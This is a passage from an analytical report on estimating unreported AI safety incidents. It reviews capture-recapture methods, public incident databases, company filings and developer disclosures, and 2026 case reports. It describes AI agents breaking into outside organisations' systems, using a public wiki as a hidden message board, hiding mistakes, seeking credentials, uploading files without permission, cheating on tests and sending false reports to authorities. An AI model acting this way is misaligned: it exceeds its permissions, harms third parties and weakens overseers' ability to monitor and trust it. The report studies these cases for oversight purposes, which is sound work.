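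They then drew a second list of 250 men from the population by computer. When every man had the same chance of selection, the ordinary Lincoln-Petersen estimate and the weighted one were both close to 2,402. When the draw also favoured well-connected men, the ordinary estimate was far too low, because the same men tended to be on both lists, but the weighted estimate remained close. (The researchers had to fill in the number of acquaintances for men outside the survey, using interviews with 162 of them.)

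Berchenko and colleagues also proved that the weights need to be right for only one of the two lists, provided that the lists are independent apart from the effect of the measured feature. An analyst of AI incidents therefore wouldn't need to know how developers decide what to disclose. It would be enough to know the relative chances that an outside search finds each incident, if developers' disclosures did not influence the search.

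The researchers also tried a more realistic second list, the men in a single age group, whose number was known from records. For the four groups aged 20 and over, the estimates averaged about 10% too high. For the 47 men under 20, the estimate was far too high and varied enormously. Later interviews suggested this was because other men did not consider young, unmarried men to be heads of household and so did not recruit them. AI incident records could have the same problem if the people who contribute to one list don't regard near misses as incidents.

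In another test, at a university with 13,510 students, a small overlap between lists led to a large overestimate. A survey passed from student to student reached 378 of them. The weighted estimate was 11,055 when the other list was the enrolment figure for white students, but 39,482 when it was the figure for Hispanic students, only eight of whom were in the survey. Lists of AI incidents could easily have overlaps of eight or fewer.

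### Wildlife collisions with hidden labels

In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) tested a method that needs only one list. They collected 4.9 million crash records from four US states and removed every field that effectively revealed whether an animal was involved. They then trained a classifier to recognise collisions with animals from the remaining details, such as the time of day and the number of vehicles.

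To imitate underreporting, researchers relabelled a known share of Colorado's recorded wildlife collisions as ordinary crashes. With half of the labels hidden, the recorded rate was 1.91 percentage points too low, and the method estimated a gap of 1.89. With three quarters hidden, the gap was 2.86 points and the estimate was 2.84. A classifier retrained on data with half of the labels hidden still flagged 86% of the hidden collisions.

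These results are much better than any in the capture-recapture tests, but the problem was also easier. Bello and colleagues hid only the label, so every crash was still in the file. They also chose which labels to hide without regard to the crashes' characteristics, and they note that the method would do worse if an agency omitted a distinct type of crash. The method failed in some states when the classifier had been trained on the others. For example, it estimated Iowa's rate at 1% to 3% instead of 14%, and Illinois's at almost zero instead of 5.3%.

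A developer's own test logs resemble the crash file. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests for incidents, it had every run on file, whether or not anyone had recognised a problem in it. A classifier could estimate how many incidents such a review had missed, which would help measure the recognition part of the reporting probability. It could not estimate how many incidents a developer had recognised but kept out of a public record, because that record contains no trace of them. The results from Iowa and Illinois also suggest that a classifier trained on one developer's logs would need recalibrating before use on another's.

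### The six conditions for incident reports

Several of Theodoro's conditions are likely to fail when applied to AI incidents. The condition that there is no counter is the easiest to meet, since no one numbers all AI incidents. But if a developer numbers its internal incident files, a regulator with access to them could see how many incidents the developer has recognised and would need to estimate only the rest.

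Exact matching will often fail at present because public repositories define incidents differently and, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out, may record related events separately. Developers could fix this by citing the AI Incident Database's record numbers in their own disclosures. The database already groups public reports into incident records, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. Careful matching by hand may also be enough for a few dozen distinctive incidents. In Theodoro's main test, where few actions were alike, matching without identifiers gave the same coverage.

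Loss in blocks is almost certain for AI incidents, because one decision by a developer can determine whether many of them become public. Theodoro's remedy measures the variation between sessions, and each run had 24 sessions. An analyst of AI incidents would have to measure the variation between developers, and there may be too few developers to do that well. The remedy also did little when all three logs of an episode had the same loss rate, raising coverage only from 43% to 50% on the office tasks. A secretive developer could cause a similar shared loss by disclosing little and also making its incidents harder for outsiders to find.

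Public databases rely on much of the same news coverage, so comparing them with each other does not provide a different kind of record. Companies' own filings would, but *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents studied. A better candidate is the dataset that the research lab Transluce built from public traces of agent activity, which *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes as independent of the developer. It can provide a different kind of record for agents that act on the public internet.

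Incidents that stay inside a company will not meet the requirement that two records list every incident individually. If a model misbehaves in an internal test without affecting outsiders, only the developer can record the incident, and even the developer may not. According to *Deviant Machines*, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases.

Internal incidents also make equal visibility the condition most likely to fail badly. It requires that outsiders be as likely to find the incidents developers withhold as the ones they disclose, but developers have the least reason to disclose incidents that nobody else can discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 incidents leave public traces and 50 do not. Developers disclose 30 of the first group and 5 of the second, 35 in all. Researchers find 20 incidents, all from the first group, including 12 that developers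 disclosed. The estimate is 35 × 20/12, or about 58, when the true total is 100, and researchers could not detect the error from the two lists.

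## Public incident databases: what their overlaps and gaps show

Three public databases are the obvious lists to compare in a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. All three draw on news coverage, which limits the kinds of incident they can contain and makes their overlap hard to interpret.

### How the databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began with web searches. A research assistant took key words from an initial set of links, searched Google for them, and opened the results on the first three pages that looked relevant. The AIID describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", rather than all incidents known within the AI industry, because it covers events that appeared in the popular or research press.

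Curators compile the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository by hand. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes algorithms and automation other than AI. The third database is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry supplies AIM with news events that involve AI. AIM also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

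In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from the three databases to study how organisations respond to incidents.

| Database | How it finds entries | Entries collected |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers submit reports | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC | Curators select cases from public sources | 1,478 |
| AIM | Software groups news stories | 7,027 |

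AIM is more than twice as large as the other two databases combined, probably because it collects entries automatically and includes hazards. Its size doesn't mean it misses fewer incidents of any particular kind.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that build up slowly or are spread thinly across many people. The OECD accepts that AIM's entries are probably only a subset of incidents worldwide. It planned to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make AIM less dependent on journalists.

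### Merging the three databases

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases into 9,001 distinct incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then used a language model to remove AIM events in which no harm occurred or AI played no part. Finally, they grouped similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other and used the model to decide which of them described the same incident. They counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident.

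The result differs from a count of safety incidents in the sense used so far. It excludes many near misses, because the screening dropped AIM's hazards, and it includes a lot of deliberate misuse, such as scams that use faked video. Misuse accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents, while failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves account for only 13%, or roughly 1,200.

A two-list estimate needs m, the number of incidents that appear on both lists. Allmendinger and colleagues report 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM. When an AIM record duplicated an incident in one of the other databases, they merged it into that incident, so the 6,129 are incidents that only AIM recorded. They do not report m, which here is the number of the 2,872 incidents that AIM also recorded.

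If we treat AIID and AIAAIC as one list and AIM as the other, AIM's list has 6,129 + m incidents, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

N̂ = 2,872 × (6,129 + m)/m.

The table shows the estimate for three invented values of m.

| Incidents on both lists (invented) | Estimated total | Implied number on neither list |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38,077 | 29,076 |
| 1,000 | 20,474 | 11,473 |
| 2,000 | 11,673 | 2,672 |

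The unreported share could thus be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the total, depending on the number of duplicates. Popchanovska and colleagues left duplicates in their 9,705 entries, but subtracting the 9,001 merged incidents from that total doesn't give the number of duplicates, because the two teams collected different sets of records and only one screened out hazards.

An analyst would need to know which of the three databases recorded each incident to make a three-list estimate, which could allow for some dependence between databases. The analyst would also have to compare only incidents that all three could have included. A controversy over a simple algorithm might belong in AIAAIC but not in AIM, and counting it as one that AIM missed would inflate the estimated total.

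The merging rules would also need to change. Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong match erases an incident, while a missed match only leaves a duplicate. This is sensible when building a collection, where a missed match adds one to a count of thousands. In a two-list estimate, a missed match also lowers m, the overlap. If the true overlap were 1,000 and the model missed 100 of those matches, the list sizes would stay at 2,872 and 7,129, but the estimate would rise by 11%, from about 20,500 to about 22,700.

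### What shared news coverage does to the estimate

Even if the overlap were measured perfectly, the estimated total would be too low, because all three databases draw on the same news stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 incidents occur and the press covers 2,000 of them. Of those, 400 are big stories, which each of two databases records with probability 0.9. The other 1,600 are small stories, which the first database records with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.2. On average, the first database then holds 840 incidents, the second holds 680, and they share 420. The estimated total is 840 × 680/420 = 1,360.

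This estimate is 640 short of the number of incidents that the press covered, because the big stories inflate the overlap. Estimating big and small stories separately would correct that error. No data in the databases could correct for the other 8,000 incidents, which had no chance of entering either one. News-based lists can therefore give, at best, an estimate of the number of incidents that could have made the news.

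Databases also reuse each other's records. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists a fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which consists of relabeled AIID records. Every incident in it is also in AIID, so a two-list estimate using both would put the number of incidents missing from AIID at zero.

A more useful second list would come from a source other than the press. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The authorities do not have to publish these reports, so for now only they could match them against the news-based databases.

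### What companies report to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose in public filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the merged incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They matched 1,901 incidents to a company that had filed an annual report before the incident and another periodic report after it.

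The companies themselves reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%. They reported 27 in current filings, which announce events between regular reports, and 6 in annual or quarterly reports. The search covered current filings up to 90 days after an incident's recorded date, plus the next annual or quarterly report.

An earlier study found a similar share. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 AIID incidents to 21 companies and searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident. They classified each incident by the strongest disclosure they found: the incident itself, a directly related legal consequence, a generic risk, or nothing related. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the share of incidents that were themselves disclosed as 1.3%, which is 4 of the 307. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.3%, so the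 two results are compatible, but they are not independent because both studies used AIID.

The 1.7% figure is the chance that an incident already in a database also appears in a filing. It is not the chance that an incident enters a database, so it is the wrong reporting probability for the Horvitz-Thompson formula. Dividing the 1,901 matched incidents by it gives about 109,500, which is not a valid estimate of the total.

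If someone counted all the incidents in the filings, the figure could be used to weight them. With a hypothetical count of 50, the estimate would be 50 × 1,901/33, or about 2,900 incidents at companies of this kind. The study doesn't provide that count because it searched the filings for known incidents. But its data label passages in which a company says a harm has already occurred, and a count could start from those.

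Even then, the two lists would have to be independent, and they probably are not. Press coverage can make an incident matter to investors, and a filing can lead to press coverage. Both effects would raise the overlap and lower the estimate.

The 1.7% figure also covers only disclosure in filings, not disclosure in general. A developer that described an incident in detail on its own website but not in a filing would count as not having reported it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent, may be too small to matter to a reasonable investor.

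The matched incidents are also unrepresentative. Five companies account for 76% of them. The study excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Misuse makes up 8% of the matched incidents, compared with 43% of all 9,001, partly because many misuse cases name no company. A rate from this group may not apply to the developers whose unreported incidents are of most interest.

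In the same study, for half of the matched incidents, the company's filings named the type of risk involved. This is not a reporting rate, because the filings usually gave only a general warning that the company's AI might cause such harm, and often did so before the incident.

These warnings show how disclosure varies with incentives. Filings named the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the information environment. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the difference to cost, because a person harmed by a privacy violation can sue, but few people have a claim when harm falls on the public as a whole.

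Disclosure also changed for reasons unrelated to companies' own incidents. The share of companies warning of any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 6% of new warnings followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. If outside events affect incident reporting in a similar way, a reporting probability measured in one year could soon be out of date.

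### Incidents posted by users

Users of AI systems often publish evidence that newspapers never report. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chat logs suggesting that an AI system had pursued aims its user did not intend, concealed what it was doing, or both. They call both together "scheming" and either one alone "scheming-related".

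The search returned about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents. In one, a volunteer rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer.

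The total depends heavily on the cut-off, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A minimum score of 6 would leave 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would leave 30. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other. This supports the scoring but doesn't establish what the cut-off should be.

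Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. Many users don't post what they see, some don't recognise it as unusual, and confidentiality prevents many professional developers from sharing it. They say it is impossible to determine how much higher the true rate is without developers' internal monitoring data.

They also found that AIID held only a small fraction of their incidents, which is direct evidence that news-based databases miss a whole class of events. A capture-recapture estimate from the two lists would again be too low, because journalists find stories on X and the overlap would therefore consist largely of posts that went viral. The researchers mention, for example, an incident involving the coding company Replit that surfaced on X first and then attracted wide attention.

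### Incidents collected by an evaluator

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intention. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies taking part in its assessment shared the other 2 anonymously.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by raw count would make Anthropic look the worst, but the difference may only reflect how much it publishes and in what form.

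The 18 cases from METR's own tests are a selection too. METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, and listed those it considered most interesting after a quick review. Weighting the 18 cases would not help, because METR did not choose them at random. The count of more than 100 is the better figure for its tests, though METR notes that there were probably further attempts that did not succeed.

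None of the agents on the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on any list. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

### Reading counts as lower bounds

Given these gaps, the cautious choice is to treat a database count as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues call it a "hard lower bound", since the true harm cannot be less than the harm already recorded. Aviation offers a precedent for this caution. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that NASA's voluntary reporting system combines multiple reports of the same event, but that NASA states the data cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

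A count of reported incidents is a minimum for the true total only if its entries are genuine, distinct and fit the definition of an incident. News-based databases include allegations, and some of the screenshots on X may be fakes or ordinary errors that users mistook for incidents. If a manual check found that 10% of the 698 incidents were not genuine, the minimum would be about 628.

Counts also depend on the unit, because one database entry can represent many cases. Mengesha and colleagues used AIID to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one case, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of those 12, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, which presumably accounted for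 nearly all of the cases. The minimum for 2025 therefore depends on how an analyst reads a few entries.

Two minimums also can't show whether the true number rose or fell. The number of incidents found on X rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, but if both figures are minimums, the true number could have stayed at 400 throughout or fallen from 1,000 to 400. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that AIID's yearly counts continue to change, even for past years.

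### The unknown number of uses

Knowing the true number of incidents would still not reveal whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that raw counts combine:

expected reports = uses × incidents per use × reporting probability.

The number of reported incidents depends on exposure (how much AI systems are used), the risk per use, and the chance that an incident is reported. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects only for the chance of reporting. If incidents rise from 100 to 300 while uses rise from 1 million to 6 million, the number of incidents triples but the risk per use halves.

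Incidents reported on X rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. If the growth in posts measures people's willingness to post, adjusting for it leaves a 2.9-fold increase in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that this could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, wider use of AI agents, or a change in what people report. Several new agent products appeared during those months, and if use of agents nearly tripled, that could explain the remaining increase without any change in the models' behaviour.

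Developers rarely publish how often people use a system for a particular purpose. Their own tests are an exception, because the logs record every run. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That is a rate of detected incidents per run, which no news-based database can provide, but it applies only to those tests.

Where exposure is unknown, Mengesha and colleagues estimate it from partial sources such as surveys and census data. They then ask whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling, rather than what their exact levels are. The reporting probability cancels out of this comparison only if it stays constant.

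The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor u, chosen so that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. In the example above, the central estimates show risk per use halving. If u is 3 for each year's incidents and 2 for each year's uses, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that risk per use fell is about 77%. Mengesha and colleagues advise against making an estimate when the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

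## Case reports from 2026: what developers disclosed and what others found

Between July and October 2026, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems or misused public websites, mostly during tests. For many of these cases, companies, victims and journalists have published when the incident happened, when the developer found out and when the public did. The date the developer found out is the most useful for estimating reporting probabilities, because it helps distinguish incidents the developer didn't notice from those it knew about but didn't disclose.

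The table lists the main cases in the order they became public. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the date is unclear.

| Case | Happened | Developer knew | Public knew | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | July | 20 July, with early signs in May | 16 July (breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
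| Anthropic models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions online during a UK government test | Before August | — | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| A Meta model gained unauthorised access to outside systems | — | Probably by late July | By early September | Meta |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | From May | Reportedly weeks before the public | 4 September | Outside researchers |
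| An earlier Anthropic model broke into outside systems | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models hid mistakes, sought credentials and uploaded files without permission (six reports) | From October 2025 | — | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | — | A month before it told the government | By 23 September | OpenAI, to the government |
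| An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic, to the police |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live government website | May and August | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic, to the State Department |

If we count Anthropic's first three, Google's three and OpenAI's six separately, and every other row as one, the table contains 20 incidents.

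The date when a developer "knew" about an incident is not always clear. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, weeks before the breach. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. A security alert on 19 July started the investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face a day later. Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July, so the incident was public for five days before anyone could have listed it under OpenAI.

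### Slow detection and slow disclosure

Anthropic's delays came mostly from slow detection. It published its first three incidents within six days of finding them. It did not find the January incident until August, because its first search had missed a set of test transcripts, and it published that incident on 9 September.

The false murder tip followed the same pattern. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it. But Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) points out that Anthropic detected the tip only in late September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates the notification to 7 October. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

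OpenAI took longer on the disclosure step, at least for the wiki and the Medicare portal. At Google, the two steps took about the same time. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, dates the incidents to May. Irregular, the company that ran the tests, said it notified all the relevant labs in late July, and the public found out in mid-September.

These delays can make a recent period look much safer than it was. At least eight of the 20 incidents had begun by the end of June: Anthropic's from January, at least one of its next three, Google's three, the German wiki, the first visa application and at least one of OpenAI's six. None was public by then, so an analyst who closed the record on 30 June would have had none of them to weight. A count made in December 2026 has the same problem with autumn incidents, which have had less time to surface than those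 from the spring.

An analyst who knew how long incidents take to become public could correct for this. If half of them became public within four months, each incident reported in a record that closed four months after it happened would count as two. But delays are known only for incidents that have already become public, so the data leave out the longest delays and the incidents that will never become public.

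### Reasons for waiting, and objections

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare case, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to waiting before disclosing. In its July report, the company described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after closer analysis, it had concluded that the models were misaligned because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. The quick search also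 missed the January incident.

Still, the July report disclosed that the incidents had happened and roughly how many there were, which is the information needed for a count, and Anthropic could correct the diagnosis later. A short early notice followed by a full report would meet both concerns.

People disagree about whether OpenAI was waiting to disclose the German wiki incident or concealing it. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* summarises a Reuters report, based on four anonymous sources, that some OpenAI researchers wanted to investigate further but that others, including members of the legal team, suppressed those efforts. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI also wrote, in a post that Gizmodo quoted, that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

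Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the outside researchers' report on the wiki, answered that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. The lack of common standards explains why companies report differently, but it did not prevent OpenAI from publishing what it knew.

Outsiders often cannot check when a company learned of an incident. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the site that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. Without the date a company learned of an incident, an analyst cannot separate the time it took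 to detect the incident from the time it took to disclose it.

Companies can also disclose an incident but withhold details that an analyst would need. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the October cases, which Anthropic considered much less severe than its earlier ones, but does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic said it withheld the names at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are sensible, but an unnamed case is difficult to match against another list. Outsiders could identify the visa applications and the murder tip only because the State Department and the police spoke publicly.

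### How one disclosure led to others

Capture-recapture needs lists that do not influence one another, but most of the 2026 disclosures followed from earlier ones. OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Anthropic told Irregular its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified other labs at about the same time. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its January incident while assembling files for METR's investigation of the first three. The researchers who found the German wiki were searching the internet for rogue agents because of the Hugging Face breach.

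The wiki report prompted further searches. Within hours, an independent researcher in Germany had given the report's data to an AI agent and told it to look for similar posts elsewhere, according to Axios. A group of volunteers has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but much of it is unconfirmed and most of the sites have no known link to any company. These finds could be new incidents, parts of the wiki episode or the work of another developer's agents, so analysts cannot yet add them to any company's total.

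Suppose we nevertheless treat developers and outsiders as two independent lists. Outsiders published six of the 20 incidents first: the Hugging Face breach, the UK test, the wiki and Google's three. Developers disclosed the other 14. OpenAI also found the Hugging Face breach through its own security alert, so the developers' list has 15 incidents and the two lists share one. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 15 × 6/1 = 90.

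But developers also confirmed or discussed the incidents that outsiders had published first. If those count as disclosures, the developers' list contains all 20 incidents, the overlap is six, and the estimate is 20 × 6/6 = 20, which implies that none are missing. If OpenAI identified the Hugging Face breach only because Hugging Face had announced it, the overlap in the first version falls to zero and the formula gives no finite answer. None of these results is a usable estimate. They differ because the lists are dependent, which more careful counting would not change.

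Irregular, the shared evaluator, confirmed that the problem behind Google's incidents had also caused similar ones at other labs. If every affected lab knew by late July, differences in detection cannot explain why Anthropic published within days and Google confirmed its incidents seven weeks later. According to Fischer and Presta, Google did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

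One case per company is not enough to estimate a rate, and the comparison would miss any lab that received Irregular's notice but never disclosed the incident. However, Irregular must know which labs it notified. Its notices record incidents that developers knew about, so anyone with access to them could check how many became public.

### Failures of testing or failures of the model

The companies also classified similar events differently. Google's statement, as Sabin quotes it, mentions changes in Irregular's testing processes but not misalignment. Gemini had been trying to break into a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies. Anthropic also first called its incidents operational failures, but later reclassified them.

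A register of misalignment incidents would therefore have included none of these cases in August. By mid-September it would have included Anthropic's four, but even after Google's announcement it might still have left out Google's three. Google would then appear to have had no such incidents, although the events were similar and took place in tests by the same evaluator. A register of unauthorised access to outside systems would have included all seven, because that definition depends on what the model did, not why.

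The UK AI Security Institute counts the UK test as one incident, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 with its Mythos 5 model.

### Why the cases do not give a rate for each developer

In the table, OpenAI disclosed eight of its nine incidents (if we credit it with disclosing the Hugging Face breach), Anthropic six of seven, and Google none of three. These shares aren't reporting rates, because they count only the incidents that surfaced.

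The two can be very different. Suppose a developer discloses each incident with probability p and outsiders find each with probability q, independently. The developer's share of the incidents that surface is then

p/(p + q − pq).

The share is 0.89 if p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, and 0.90 if p is 0.08 and q is 0.01. Nine known incidents would imply a total of about 10 in the first case and about 100 in the second. OpenAI's eight out of nine is consistent with both, so it provides almost no information about the total.

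Google's zero out of three is also ambiguous, because Google may rarely disclose incidents, or it may have had only these three and handled them badly. Google might not be in the table if a newspaper had not pursued the story. Other developers may be missing because they had no incidents, because they did not look for them, or because nobody asked about them.

### OpenAI's new disclosure procedure

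OpenAI's probability of reporting an incident likely changed on 16 September, when it announced a disclosure procedure along with six incident reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

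Before this, some incidents took much longer to be published. The earliest behaviour in the six reports dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. One report combines two unauthorised uploads, in October and January, so the analyst must still decide what counts as one incident, even if every incident is reported quickly.

The procedure will probably affect some kinds of incident more than others. The slowest track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, and Fried and Sabin report no fixed deadline for it. The Hugging Face breach, the wiki and the Medicare portal all involved third parties, so the six-day and 12-day limits might not have applied to any of them. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it says security and legal obligations can delay the details.

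Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has ten incidents a year that stay inside the company and ten that affect others. Within a month of an incident, it used to publish 20% of each kind, and under the new procedure it publishes 90% of the internal ones and 40% of the others. Its monthly reports would then cover 13 incidents a year instead of 4, and the share involving third parties would fall from 50% to 31%. Readers could conclude that incidents had more than tripled and become less serious, though neither had changed. An analyst would need separate weights for each kind of incident before and after September.

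The procedure starts when an employee flags something, so it does not directly improve detection. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed. OpenAI could therefore change or abandon the procedure without breaking any law, and if it did, the weights would have to change again.

### What the law requires developers to report

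Laws could make reporting more uniform, but only for the incidents they cover. The main ones are as follows.

| Law | Applies from | What developers must report | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (15-day reports) |
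| New York's RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Already applies | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the Hugging Face breach was its first prominent test. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the site, the reporting duty covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, injury or death. It also reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta and wiki cases known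 by early September. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout had clearly met the threshold that the three states share.

At least 11 of the 20 incidents in the table happened during tests. If California's law excludes those, they have no chance of appearing in the state's record of mandatory reports, so positivity fails for more than half of the table. The New York and Illinois laws set shorter deadlines, which will speed up reports of qualifying incidents but won't add reports of other incidents.

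The EU's reporting requirements are less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. But Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI may not have been obliged to report it. The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. If developers interpret the definition differently, the more cautious ones will report more, and their higher counts will partly reflect that interpretation.

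No regulator's count is available to compare with the public cases. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official page on California's law, says that developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially, but it does not give the number received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Even a published count of zero would not show whether they were. The duty to report incidents has not yet taken effect in New York and Illinois.

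*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the publicly known 2026 breakouts did not expose personal data.

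### The White House disclosure process

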